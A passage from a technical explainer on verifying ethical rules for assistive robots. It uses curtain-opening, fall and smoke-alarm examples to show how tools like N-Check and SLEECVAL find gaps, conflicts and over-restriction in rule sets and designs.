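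The simplest rule to add is the negation of the concern. A concern of the form "exists e and p while response" becomes the rule "when e and p then not response". For example, negating C1 gives R2, which forbids opening the curtain for 20 minutes after the user starts undressing. Every trace either contains the concern or obeys its negation, so the new rule removes exactly the traces that contain the concern. Any other addition that closes the gap must also remove those traces, and may remove more.

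This is useful to know when the new rule blocks something the robot is meant to do. Suppose the home wants the robot to be able to open the curtains for an undressed user who is very distressed:

```
exists UndressingStarted and highlyDistressed
while OpenCurtain within 20 minutes
```

R2 makes this purpose impossible to satisfy, so the rules are now over-restrictive. Adding another rule would not help, because every trace that satisfies the purpose also contains C1. The group has to add "and not highlyDistressed" to C1 and to R2's trigger.

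### What the nine groups changed

In the N-Check study, the participants repaired the faults in the same session in which they judged them. Feng and colleagues recorded 87 changes to rules:

| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a rule | 52 | 60% |
| Refined a rule | 20 | 23% |
| Deleted a rule | 9 | 10% |
| Merged rules | 6 | 7% |

The participants also added 15 events or measures. They classed one fault, in the driver-attention system, as too complex.

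These figures cover every type of fault, including conflicts and redundant rules. The emergency-vehicle awareness system has a large effect on them because its group added 20 rules to the 19 it started with. Without that system, additions make up 52% of the changes.

The best evidence on gaps alone comes from the two systems that had no other faults. For the health-sensor network, Feng and colleagues closed three gaps with three new rules and three new definitions. For the data-agreement checker, they closed four gaps by adding four rules, refining one and deleting two. That is about one new rule per gap. They don't explain the two deletions, though the new rules may have replaced the old ones. They count the edits but not any faults the edits introduced.

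### What each change can break

Adding a rule r can only shrink the allowed behaviour:

$$L(\text{Rules} \cup \{r\}) = L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(\{r\}) \subseteq L(\text{Rules})$$

If no allowed trace contained a concern before, none does afterwards, so adding a rule never reopens a closed concern. The same goes for lengthening a ban or removing an exception that has no response of its own. It also goes for shortening a deadline, as long as the rule has no "otherwise". (With an "otherwise", a shorter deadline also starts the fallback earlier, which can allow new traces.)

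Deleting a rule, extending a deadline, shortening a ban or adding an exception without a response either expands the allowed behaviour or leaves it unchanged. Any concern that the old rule helped to exclude may therefore return.

| Change | Cannot cause | Can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tightening | New gaps | Conflicts, redundant rules, over-restriction |
| Loosening | New over-restriction | Gaps, conflicts, redundant rules |
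| Replacing one response with another | | Any of these |

Loosening the rules can cause a conflict when the old rule kept the robot out of a situation where two other rules clash. Suppose a group had written "when OpenCurtainRequest then not UndressingStarted within 30 minutes". The group should delete this rule, since a robot can't stop somebody undressing. But while the rule is there, the solver excludes every case where a user undresses within 30 minutes of a request, so it can't find a conflict that depends on this.

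Tightening a rule can create or move a conflict with another rule. In the smoke-alarm example, shortening the 300-second limit to 60 seconds closes the gap, but the new limit can conflict with the other rule, which forbids a call for 600 seconds after the robot finds somebody on the floor who refuses one. If the alarm goes off 400 seconds into this ban, the old limit let the robot wait until the ban ended and then call. The new limit requires it to call by second 460, while the ban is still in force.

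In their 2024 paper on language models, Feng and colleagues recommend fixing vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then gaps and over-restriction together, and finally redundant rules. Conflicts come first partly because they can hide gaps and make useful rules look redundant. If one rule requires B whenever A occurs and another forbids B for ten minutes after A, then no allowed trace contains A. A third rule, "when A then C", appears redundant because nothing can trigger it. A group that deleted this rule would need it again after fixing the conflict.

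A full run takes less than a minute on rule sets of this size, so a group can rerun everything after each change. The run should include concerns the group has already closed, much as programmers keep old tests to catch bugs that come back.

### The conflict between R1 and R2

R2 closes C1 but conflicts with R1, which gives the robot 30 minutes to open the curtain after a request. Suppose the request comes at minute 0 and the user starts undressing at minute s, before the robot has opened the curtain. R2 keeps the curtain shut until minute s + 20. No time is left to obey R1 if

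$$s \leq 30 \quad \text{and} \quad s + 20 \geq 30$$

so the rules conflict whenever undressing starts between 10 and 30 minutes after the request. Here is the case s = 15:

```
minutes               0              15             30   35
R1: open by 30        [-----------------------------]
R2: keep shut                        [-------------------]
```

The robot could have opened the curtain before minute 15, but it had no duty to hurry and couldn't know what the user was about to do. By minute 15 it hasn't broken any rules yet, but whatever it does next will break one.

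Shortening R2's ban to 10 minutes makes C1 possible again, because the user could start undressing at minute 0 and the curtain could open at minute 11. It also doesn't remove the conflict with R1, since undressing that starts 20 to 30 minutes after the request still leaves no time to open the curtain. Even a ban lasting a single instant would conflict with R1 if the user started undressing exactly 30 minutes after the request.

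Calinescu and colleagues make a repair of this kind to the home-care robot. One of its rules requires a call to emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids the call for four minutes if somebody on the floor doesn't agree to it. (The ban is three minutes in their text but four in their table of rules.) They shorten the ban to one minute, which works when the robot finds the person before the alarm goes off.

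The rules still conflict when the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot hasn't yet called, and between one and two minutes after the alarm it finds a responsive person on the floor who refuses a call. The one-minute ban on calling then covers all the time left. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in their description of the robot's software, so the robot would presumably call, but the published rules don't include that priority. Adding "and not smokeAlarmActive" to the ban's condition would include it, where smokeAlarmActive is a new measure that the alarm makes true.

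The smoke-alarm exception works because the alarm has already gone off when the robot finds the person. Adding "unless underDressed" to R1 doesn't help in the curtain conflict, because the user is still dressed when the request triggers the rule and undresses only afterwards.

R2 is triggered later, so an exception added to R2 could take the request into account. But the exception "unless requestPending" would let the robot open the curtain while the user undresses, which is C1 again.

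**Adding a fallback.** This leaves "otherwise", which depends on what the robot has done by the deadline:

```
R1a: when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
     otherwise TellUserDelay within 1 minute
```

If R2 keeps the curtain shut until after minute 30, the robot can explain the delay by minute 31 and obey both rules. C1 remains impossible because R2 alone excludes it.

But R1a is looser than R1. A robot can now ignore a fully dressed user for 30 minutes, announce a delay and never open the curtain. R1 excluded this concern, and R1a lets it back in:

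```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
while not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
```

A robot that can sense clothing could have a more precise fallback, since N-Check evaluates an exception inside an "otherwise" when the fallback starts:

```
R1b: when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
     otherwise (OpenCurtain within 1 minute
                unless underDressed then TellUserDelay within 1 minute)
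```

The robot may now explain instead of opening the curtain only if the user is undressed at minute 30. Otherwise, it has to open the curtain by minute 31. This still conflicts with R2 in a few cases. For example, if a user starts undressing at minute 20 and is dressed again by minute 29, R2 keeps the curtain shut until minute 40. This is a much smaller problem than a robot that never has to open the curtain, and the group might reasonably accept it or shorten R2 for users who have finished dressing.

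### Banning an act directly

R1 and R2 also did not rule out C2, the concern that the curtain opens while the user is undressed, because some users are still undressed when R2's ban ends. A longer ban would help slower users, and the language allows the time limit to be a measure, such as an estimate of how long this user usually takes. But N-Check reads that measure when the undressing starts, so the limit is still a guess.

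It would be simpler to forbid the act itself:

```
R3: when OpenCurtain and underDressed then not OpenCurtain
```

R3's response has no time limit, so it applies at the instant of the trigger. R3 therefore forbids the event that triggers it, so any trace that triggers R3 violates it. No allowed trace has the curtain opening while the user is undressed, which closes C2.

Unfortunately, N-Check would report R3 as a vacuous conflict, because the rule's trigger now occurs in no allowed trace. N-Check tests for this with the fact "exists OpenCurtain and underDressed", which is identical to C2, so the UNSAT result that proves the concern closed also marks the rule as conflicting. Feng and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions and affects any rule whose trigger is the whole of the undesired behaviour.

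A group that understands the warning can ignore it. A more serious problem is that N-Check would probably give no warning about one conflict. If the user asks for the curtain to be opened and then stays undressed for 30 minutes, R1 requires the robot to open it and R3 never permits it. This is a situational conflict by Feng and colleagues' definition, which lets a situation include future values of the measures. But their search looks for a required event blocked by a ban already in force. R3's ban comes into force only when the curtain opens, so the search finds no such event.

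The group could also write the ban as "underDressed forbids OpenCurtain", using a relation from the paper on language models. This means exactly what the group wants and causes no warning. But these relations are for facts about the world. If the group used one for a norm, the solver would leave out every trace that breaks the norm and report C2 as impossible, although no rule required the robot to keep the curtain shut. An engineer who built the robot from the rules alone would not see the ban.

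A third option is to trigger the rule slightly earlier. The hospital triage robot in the same paper has an event for intending to examine a patient, and a curtain robot could have something similar:

```
when IntentOpenCurtain and underDressed
then not OpenCurtain within 1 minute
```

This is an ordinary rule whose trigger can occur. It prevents C2 only if an intention comes less than a minute before every opening and nobody undresses in between. The engineers can probably guarantee the first condition in the robot's software, but not the second.

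### How far automatic repair has come

Participants in the N-Check study asked for suggested repairs. Feng and colleagues listed this as future work in 2024, as did Kolyakov and colleagues in 2025. For a simple concern, a tool could offer its negation as a first draft of the repair and run the other checks on it, but neither paper describes such a feature.

The 2025 tool by Kleijwegt and colleagues uses a language model to suggest repairs, but only for conflicts and redundancies. These repairs can include adding, combining, removing or modifying rules. In their small study, the groups submitted their rules for checking four and six times with the model's help, and six and eight times without it.

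If the model generated a repair that shortened R2 to settle a conflict, the tool would not show that C1 was possible again. It would be sensible to run N-Check on any repair the model generates.

Other fields have gone further. *ACoRe*, from 2023, automatically searches for ways to resolve conflicts between goals written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its search methods include genetic algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. One criterion is how close a candidate stays to the original meaning. It found several resolutions for each of 25 specifications. Hasan, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2025) evaluated how well different repair techniques work together on specifications in Alloy, another formal language.

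Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables*, also repair requirements for physical machines, but they make the requirements allow behaviour they used to forbid. Their method starts with recordings of a system that breaks a requirement and changes the requirement until every recording satisfies it. In their example, a car's engine must stay at or below 4,650 revolutions per minute, but a simulation reaches 4,765. One repair raises the limit to 4,800. Another keeps the limit but suspends it once the throttle has been above 96.3% for 2.56 seconds.

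Babikian and colleagues tested seven versions of the method on 12 requirements from six case studies. They assume that engineers have already decided that the requirement is wrong and the system is right. Given the log of a robot that had exposed somebody, the method would look for a rule that permits what the robot did.

Their criteria for a good repair could still be useful for closing gaps. They prefer a repair that stays close to the original wording and is still informative. A limit of 46,500 revolutions would fit the recordings too, but it would be useless. Similarly, a rule that forbids opening the curtains at all would close C1 and C2 but leave the robot unable to do its job. N-Check's over-restriction test can catch this if the group has written down what the robot is for.

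People still make the final choice. In a recent study by Silva Junior and colleagues, two requirements engineers and the medical sensor network's engineer met to resolve the conflict over tracking patients outdoors after they switch to partial monitoring. The network's engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to remove the restriction on outdoor tracking, anonymise the data and change how the network transmits it. The tool then generated a new set of rules.

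Removing that restriction allows the network to keep tracking patients outdoors after they have withdrawn consent to it, unless another rule prevents this. Anonymous data may be an acceptable compromise, but Silva Junior and colleagues don't report testing the new rules for gaps, and no patient took part in the negotiation.

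## What it means when no bad trace is found

Sometimes the solver finds no trace and reports UNSAT. For a concern c, this means

$$L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(K) \cap L(c) = \emptyset$$

where K is again the set of accepted statements that link names. No finite trace, however long, obeys every rule, fits those statements and contains the concern. A thousand successful test runs of a robot can't establish as much, because the next run might still fail.

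A wrong UNSAT answer is harder to notice than a wrong trace, because anybody can check a trace against the rules by hand, but an UNSAT answer alone gives them nothing to check. *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) gives this as a reason for checking the solver's proofs. A proof is also worth reading when the answer is right, because UNSAT doesn't always mean that the rules are good.

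### Rules that contradict each other

Take the conflicting pair of rules from Feng and colleagues:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes
```

Suppose the group worries that a dressed user's request might go unexplained:

```
exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed
while not TellUser within 5 minutes
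```

The solver returns UNSAT, although neither rule mentions TellUser, because the rules conflict. If a dressed user asks for the curtain to be opened, one rule requires the robot to open it within 30 minutes and the other forbids opening it for 40. No allowed trace contains such a request, with or without an explanation, so the opposite concern, that the robot does explain, is also UNSAT. In a real care home, dressed users would still ask, and the robot would break one of the rules each time, but neither rule would require it to explain.

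The proof would reveal the problem. It uses the request, the condition and the two time limits, but never the clause about TellUser.

With more rules, a conflict like this can be harder to see. These three are constructed, following the pattern of an example by Feng and colleagues:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 5 minutes
when SupportCalled then UnlockDoor within 5 minutes
when UserFallen then not UnlockDoor within 10 minutes
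```

After a fall, the robot must unlock the door within ten minutes, but the third rule forbids that. So no allowed trace contains a fall, and every concern about falls is UNSAT. Checking the rules in pairs can't reveal this conflict, because any two of them still allow a fall. Calinescu and colleagues recommend using LEGOS-SLEEC alongside the process-algebra checker, which works on pairs.

When no bad trace is found, a useful test is to search for the concern's event and condition alone, here "exists OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed". If that is UNSAT too, the clean result is not evidence about explanations. Checking whether the rules are satisfiable together doesn't help, because a trace in which nothing happens always obeys all of them.

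A conflict can also remove only some traces. With R1 and R2, the solver leaves out cases where they clash but still finds other traces in which somebody undresses, so the test above passes. The group therefore has to resolve conflicts before testing for gaps. Even then, a few may remain, because N-Check doesn't look for what Feng and colleagues call transitive situational conflicts, in which no ban directly blocks the rule's response.

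Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes similar tests in a verification tool for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A rule in this tool lists some preconditions and then makes an assertion. In one example, the preconditions require a number to be both above 2 and below 1. No number qualifies, so the rule passes whatever the contract does. The tool catches this by ignoring the assertion and checking whether any run can reach the end of the rule.

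No run reaches the assertion in another of Certora's examples, although the example looks reasonable. It calls a deposit function and then a transfer function with the same payment attached to both calls, but the deposit fails without a payment and the transfer fails with one. The tool runs these checks only if the user turns them on.

### Concerns that can't happen

The fault may also lie in the concern. Suppose a group worries that the robot will remind somebody to take their medicine only once:

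```
exists ReminderGiven while not ReminderGiven within 60 minutes
```

This is UNSAT under any rules because the 60 minutes include the moment they start, so the first reminder already counts as a reminder within the hour. Certora warns of a similar mistake, in which an assertion about what follows when a number is below zero always passes if the number can't be negative.

To catch a mistake like this, search for the concern with no rules at all. The solver should find a trace. If it doesn't, the group has to rewrite the concern. Altogether, four searches separate the possible reasons for an UNSAT answer:

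| Search for | Using | If the answer is UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| The concern | Nothing else | The concern contradicts itself |
| The concern | K | The statements about names exclude it |
| The concern's event and condition | K and the rules | The rules exclude the whole situation, possibly because they conflict |
| The concern | K and the rules | If the other three searches found traces, the rules prevent the concern |

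Some concerns have no "while" part, such as C2, in which the curtain opens when the user is undressed. For these concerns, the last two searches are the same, so the third should use the event alone. Under R3, which bans what C2 describes, the solver still finds a trace in which the curtain opens for a dressed user, so R3 doesn't keep the curtain closed in every case.

### Searches that stop early

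LEGOS reports bounded-UNSAT when it reaches its size limit, which readers could mistake for UNSAT. With a limit of 10 objects, for example, the solver would miss a concern that takes six events at different times if each event triggers a rule, because each event also needs a snapshot of the measures, making at least 12 objects. The obvious remedy is to raise the limit and search again.

No limit is high enough for every problem. In the paper that introduced LEGOS, Feng and colleagues start from a logic for legal requirements that can describe a running computer program. No procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will stop, so no procedure can settle every question in that logic. SLEEC rules are much simpler, so this result doesn't automatically apply to them.

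A second solver offers some protection against errors in the first. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) encodes LEGOS's problems in other ways, leaving the quantifiers to a general-purpose solver. Its set-based encoding was more effective than one with ordinary quantifiers on problems that have a solution, so it is more useful for finding gaps than for confirming that there are none.

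### Rules that don't match their authors' intentions

An UNSAT answer applies to the formal rules, which may differ from what their writers intended. Acar and Goldweber (2026) study this problem in *Safe Autoformalization* for formulas that language models write. They argue that a formula doesn't need to match the intention exactly, but that the acceptable mismatch depends on how the formula is used. A formula that somebody enforces must be *sufficient*, meaning that it allows nothing the author meant to forbid, while one that somebody relies on must be *necessary*, meaning that it forbids nothing the author meant to allow.

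A search for gaps relies on the rules to exclude traces. Its clean result therefore carries over to the rules as their authors meant them if

$$L(\text{Meant}) \subseteq L(\text{Formal})$$

If the formal rules are too loose, the solver considers extra traces and may report a false gap. If they are too strict, it leaves out traces that the authors meant to allow, and may miss one that contains the concern. The definition of the concern should err on the side of being too broad, because a narrow one can also miss bad traces.

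Suppose R2's author meant a ten-minute wait, but somebody wrote 20 in the formal rule by mistake. The solver reports that C1 is impossible. That result holds for a robot built from the formal rule, which waits 20 minutes, but a robot built from the author's notes might open the curtain at minute 12, while the user is still undressed.

Acar and Goldweber have a language model propose several formulas for a sentence, and a solver orders them from strict to loose. For "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", the strictest candidates require an encrypted connection on which both sides prove their identity, plus either a signed token or an approved network address. A looser one requires only that connection, and the loosest accepts any valid credentials. The method starts with the strict formulas and moves to a looser one only if a language model judges that the extra cases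 it allows still satisfy the sentence. It stops at the loosest formula that is safe to enforce. A search in the other direction finds the strictest formula that is safe to rely on. If the two differ, the group still has to decide the cases between them.

They tested the method on security properties from Amazon Web Services, where both work. In 20 cases judged by experts, it always chose a safe formula, though that result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. A majority vote among the candidates chose an unsafe formula in 25% of those cases. So did the same model when it judged each formula as a whole, without the ordering, and it rejected every candidate in another 30%. In a further 152 cases, the method chose at least three unsafe formulas. Cloud security is also very different from care-home deadlines. A group without such a tool can show the rule's author a few traces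 near the rule's limits, such as one in which a curtain opens at minute 12, and ask whether the rule should allow them.

Exceptions need particular care, because researchers still disagree about "unless". Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, reject the reading that Troquard and colleagues take from Quine. They argue that it leads to inconsistencies when one exception follows another, and they rewrite the nursing-home rule like this:

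- If the user is dressed, open the curtains.
- Otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed.
- Otherwise, open them.

This version gives a response for every case, but it reverses the order of priority. The first condition that holds now decides the response, whereas in a chain of "unless" clauses the last one does. The conditions also have to change, so "undressed" becomes "dressed" and "highly distressed" becomes "not highly distressed", because keeping the original conditions would produce a different rule.

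### What the model leaves out

R3 forbids the robot from opening the curtain while underDressed is true, so C2 is impossible under R3. But the robot sets underDressed from its sensor readings. If a sensor misreads a bare shoulder as a beige shirt, the robot can obey R3 and still expose somebody.

To represent this, a group can add a second measure for the user's actual state and use it in the concern:

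```
exists OpenCurtain and actuallyUndressed
```

The solver then finds a trace in which actuallyUndressed is true and underDressed is false. Adding a statement that the two always agree would remove the trace, but that is an assumption about the sensor that somebody would have to test.

No real sensor is perfect, so the group also needs to know how often it fails. The rule language has no probabilities, so the rules would be the same whether the sensor missed one undressed user in 100 or one in a million. At one in 100, if undressed users asked for open curtains 300 times a year, the robot would expose somebody about three times a year.

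Being dressed is also a matter of degree. Assadi and Inverardi give each type of clothing a score and treat the user as dressed if the total reaches 0.8, a threshold the user chooses. In their example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and a dress 1, so a T-shirt with trousers is enough. A nightgown scores 0.8, so the robot would open the curtains for somebody wearing one.

They estimate distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each combination of readings points to low, medium or high distress, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The final score is an average

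$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i D_i\, w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $D_i$ is one of these three values and the weight $w_i$ measures how well the readings fit that combination. A score above 0.6 counts as highly distressed. In their worked example the score is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. But a score of 0.635 could also come from 55% of the weight on medium and 45% on high, so the robot might override somebody's privacy when the readings point more to medium distress. The paper works through this one rule and doesn't report any tests with users.

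N-Check can partly handle degrees because measures can be numbers. If a rule forbids opening the curtain when a clothing score is below 60, and the concern is that the curtain opens when the score is below 80, the solver finds a trace with a score between 60 and 79. N-Check can show that the rule and the concern use different thresholds, but not which one is right.

### Concerns that nobody wrote down

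Even if the sensors are perfect and the formulas have no errors, a clean result covers only the concerns on the group's list. The dressing robot's rules use 54 events and 42 measures. Pairing each event with one measure gives 2,268 possible situations, before counting responses or time limits. Most are harmless, but no group will review them all.

Requirements engineers also have other definitions of "complete". Under one, a specification must define a response to every possible input. The curtain rule with the exception "unless underDressed" is incomplete in this sense because it doesn't define a response to a request from an undressed user. The nursing-home rule defines a response to every request.

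Passing this test doesn't make a rule set safe. A rule that always opens the curtain on request gives everybody a response but exposes some of them. The test also doesn't cover actions the robot takes without any input, such as opening the curtain without a request in the first trace for C2. On the other hand, R2 alone prevents C1 without specifying any response to a request.

Coverage measures, which software testers use to see how much of a program their tests run, can help find missing concerns. A group could list every event that appears in none of its concerns. It could also delete one rule at a time and rerun the search. If C1 is the only concern, deleting R2 makes C1 possible again, but deleting R1 doesn't change the result. Either R1 is unnecessary or it prevents something that nobody has written down. Here it prevents a robot from ignoring a request, and negating R1 gives the missing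 concern.

Coverage can't reveal a harm that the vocabulary has no event for. If the group never defined an event for recording video, it can't write rules or concerns about recording video, and the list of unused events won't include it.

### Is a complete set of rules possible?

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) may seem to suggest that a clean result is impossible. The preprint concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. A "rulebook" is a way of certifying programs in which every certificate must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

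No rulebook can certify every program that obeys a prohibition without also certifying some that break it. A program could work on a puzzle and perform a forbidden action if and only if it finds a solution. That program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that certified every safe program and no unsafe one could therefore confirm, for every computation that runs forever, that it will never stop, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows no procedure can do. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody can currently certify the program. An unsafe program is easier to identify, because running it for long enough will reveal the forbidden action.

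The argument assumes that programs can express any computation and have unlimited time and memory, that the norm judges only visible behaviour, and that every certificate is checkable. N-Check doesn't meet the first assumption because it examines rules, not programs. The proof that R2 prevents C1 is finite and checkable, though it covers infinitely many traces. Pérez-Acle's theorem allows such proofs in particular cases, since it excludes only a method that works for every program.

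The theorem is more relevant to checking whether a robot's software obeys R2. Without a limit on the software, no checker can certify every program that obeys R2. Real robots have finite memory, which makes the question decidable, but a program with m bits of memory can have $2^m$ states. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must take on the order of $2^m$ steps on some programs. A practical checker can instead accept only programs of a simple, recognisable form, which means rejecting some safe ones.

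The difficult programs also seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but running each for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length.

Each of the norms Pérez-Acle studies has a short, exact definition, but there is no procedure for checking every program against it. He doesn't claim that safe behaviour is impossible to describe with a finite set of rules. He also takes the forbidden action as given, so his theorems don't address whether a group has thought of everything it should forbid.

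## Where the check fits in assuring an autonomous system

R2 prevents C1 only for a robot that obeys R2. Before a care home trusts a particular robot, it needs answers to three questions, and the gap check answers only the first. The curtain can open at the wrong time because of a failure at any of the three:

| Question | How the robot can still expose somebody |
|---|---|
| Do the rules prevent the harm? | The rules include R1 but not R2, so the robot may open the curtain while the user undresses |
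| Does the design obey the rules? | The rules include R2, but the design opens the curtain at seven every morning, even if the user has just started undressing |
| Does the running robot obey the rules? | The design waits 20 minutes, but a programming mistake makes the robot wait 20 seconds |

Write L(Design) for the traces that the design allows and L(Robot) for the traces that the finished robot can produce. If

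$$L(\text{Robot}) \subseteq L(\text{Design}) \subseteq L(\text{Rules}) \quad \text{and} \quad L(\text{Rules}) \cap L(c) = \emptyset$$

then no trace of the robot contains the concern c. If one of these conditions fails, the robot may still behave well, but nobody has shown that it will.

### The ALMI process

Calinescu and colleagues propose a process that covers all three questions and illustrate it with their home-care robot, which is called ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction). ALMI helps somebody with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a pasta dish, and calls for help after a fall or a smoke alarm. The project defined these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The process has five stages:

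1. List what the robot can sense and do.
2. Turn general principles into SLEEC rules.
3. Check the rules for conflicts, redundancy, gaps and over-restriction.
4. Build the rules into the robot.
5. Verify that the robot's design obeys them.

In stage 2, the group chooses something the robot can detect to stand in for each principle. For autonomy, ALMI's rules use the measure humanAssents, because a robot with voice recognition can find out whether the user agrees to a call. If a rule needs an ability that the robot lacks, the team goes back to stage 1 and adds it. If the team can't complete a stage at all, it cancels the robot. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome, because it prevents the use of a robot that could violate people's norms.

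In stage 3, they found the conflict between the smoke-alarm rule and the fall rule, and the over-restriction that kept ALMI from calling an ambulance for an unconscious person. They report no insufficiency for ALMI and list no concerns. But the three rules they print do have a gap, in the rule about meals:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

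MealTime occurs when the user's scheduled mealtime arrives, and RemindLater postpones the reminder. None of the three rules requires anything after RemindLater. For a user who forgets to eat, a concern could be:

```
exists MealTime while not InformUser within 120 minutes
```

With only the relevant measure, the smallest trace would look like this:

```
Concern is raised
at time 0: MealTime
at time 0: RemindLater
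at time 0: Measure(userOccupied=True)
```

The user is busy, so the robot postpones the reminder and then never gives it. The three rules are only a sample, so the full set may deal with this. If it doesn't, the group could add "when RemindLater then InformUser within 30 minutes". Adding "unless userOccupied" to this rule to avoid interrupting the user would bring the gap back, because the user is still busy when the robot postpones the reminder.

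### A trace that breaks a rule

For stage 5, Calinescu and colleagues take a design whose engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The fall rule requires a call to emergency support within four minutes if the user agrees to one. The verification tool returns a counterexample, shown here with each tock as one minute:

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
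| 0 | Mealtime arrives, the user isn't busy, and the robot informs them |
| 1 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects somebody on the floor |
| 4 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 6 | The robot establishes that the user agrees to a call, and calls |

The call comes five minutes after the robot detects the person, so it is a minute late. The robot spends three of those minutes on the ingredients and finds out only at the end whether the user agrees to a call.

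This trace and the one about the missed meal both end badly for the user, but they call for different repairs:

| | Missed meal | Late call |
|---|---|---|
| Where the trace comes from | A search of everything the rules allow | A check of one design |
| Rules broken | None | The fall rule |
| What it shows | Some robot could do this and still comply | This design can do it, and doesn't comply |
| What has to change | The rules | The design |

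### Checking designs with process algebra

The verification tool builds on work by Yaman and colleagues, whose checker, SLEECVAL, turns each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a process algebra that counts time in "tock" events. A process describes which events can happen next. For example, one drone rule requires an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts while somebody is near. Its process waits for CameraStart, immediately reads personNearby and, if somebody is near, requires SoundAlarm before the third tock, then returns to waiting.

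To find a conflict, SLEECVAL combines two of these processes so that an event they share can happen only when both allow it. A model checker called FDR then looks for a point at which they get stuck. Here are two rules for the drone:

```
when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
then GoHome within 1 minute

when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

FDR finds a trace in which the battery runs low at 20 degrees, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. The minute is now up, so one rule requires the drone to go home, but the other still forbids it.

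SLEECVAL compares only pairs of rules that share an event, so even a set of 39 rules requires at most 741 small comparisons. But it can miss a conflict that involves three rules, and it doesn't test for gaps. LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole rule set at once and tests for gaps, but it doesn't check designs.

To check a design, engineers first draw the robot's software in RoboChart, a language of state-machine diagrams. RoboChart's own tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, and FDR compares the result with one rule at a time. Write t↾r for the trace t without the events that rule r doesn't mention. The design conforms to r if

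$$\forall t \in L(\text{Design})\;\; \exists t' \in L(r):\quad t{\upharpoonright}r = t'{\upharpoonright}r$$

where the two traces also agree on timing and on the measures that r uses. The robot is free to do other things in between, so a rule about curtains doesn't stop it from fetching a jumper.

Yaman and colleagues describe a drone design that breaks the second rule above. The camera starts while somebody is near, and the drone sounds its alarm a second later. Then the battery runs low and the drone flies home. Without the events the rule doesn't mention, the sequence is SoundAlarm followed by GoHome, well within the five-minute ban.

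Once a design passes the check, other tools can turn the RoboChart model into code. This reduces the risk that a programmer makes a mistake when implementing the design.

### A verified design that opens the curtains

Yaman and colleagues also checked a dressing robot's design against four rules. One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 60 seconds of a request. If the user is underdressed, the robot must instead refuse within 30 seconds, but if the user's distress is also above medium, it must open them.

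They report that the design obeys this rule. But the design also opens the curtains after a fall. As they describe it, the robot decides whether to call support, opens the curtains and goes back to waiting, without checking whether the user is dressed. Nobody has asked for open curtains, so the rule doesn't apply. (In their description, the robot also refuses requests from highly distressed users, which the rule doesn't allow, so the model they verified presumably differs from the description there.)

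People can easily fall while getting dressed, so this robot could open the curtains while somebody is lying half-dressed on the floor. The four rules are insufficient for the concern "exists CurtainsOpened and userUnderDressed". Verification can't reveal this, because the design breaks no rule. The group might decide that the concern is spurious, for instance if open curtains would help a neighbour notice the fall. Yaman and colleagues don't explain why the curtains open, which a gap check would have prompted the group to ask.

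The design did break one of the other rules. If the user abandons dressing, this rule gives the robot two minutes to agree on another attempt. After that, the robot must call support if the user assents. The engineers had also decided that the robot should complete a call to support within a minute of a fall. FDR found a trace in which the user falls, agrees to a call, and then abandons dressing before the call is complete. The call is due within one minute of the fall, but under SLEECVAL's interpretation, the rule about abandoned dressing blocks it for two. Yaman and colleagues suggest relaxing the deadline or treating the two kinds of call as separate events.

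On N-Check's more permissive reading, the rule wouldn't block an early call. This difference is harmless for a team that uses both tools, because a design that passes the stricter reading also passes the looser one. A missing time limit is more dangerous. For the rule "when UndressingStarted then CloseCurtain", N-Check requires the curtain to close at once, so it would report that the curtain can't stay open for five minutes after undressing starts. SLEECVAL sets no deadline, so it would accept a design that closes the curtain an hour later, and the user would be unprotected even though both results were correct.

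### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Verification checks a model of the robot, which may differ from the real robot. Calinescu and colleagues therefore add guardrails in stage 4. These are software that monitors the robot as it runs and constrains its actions when a rule applies.

Their own example shows how a mistake can enter at this point. The repaired fall rule forbids a call only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent. But they describe its guardrail as preventing the call "unless humanAssents holds", except when something more urgent applies, such as a smoke alarm. A guardrail built to this description would block the call for an unconscious person, which is the fault they repaired in stage 3. The description may just be loose, but a programmer could easily implement it as written.

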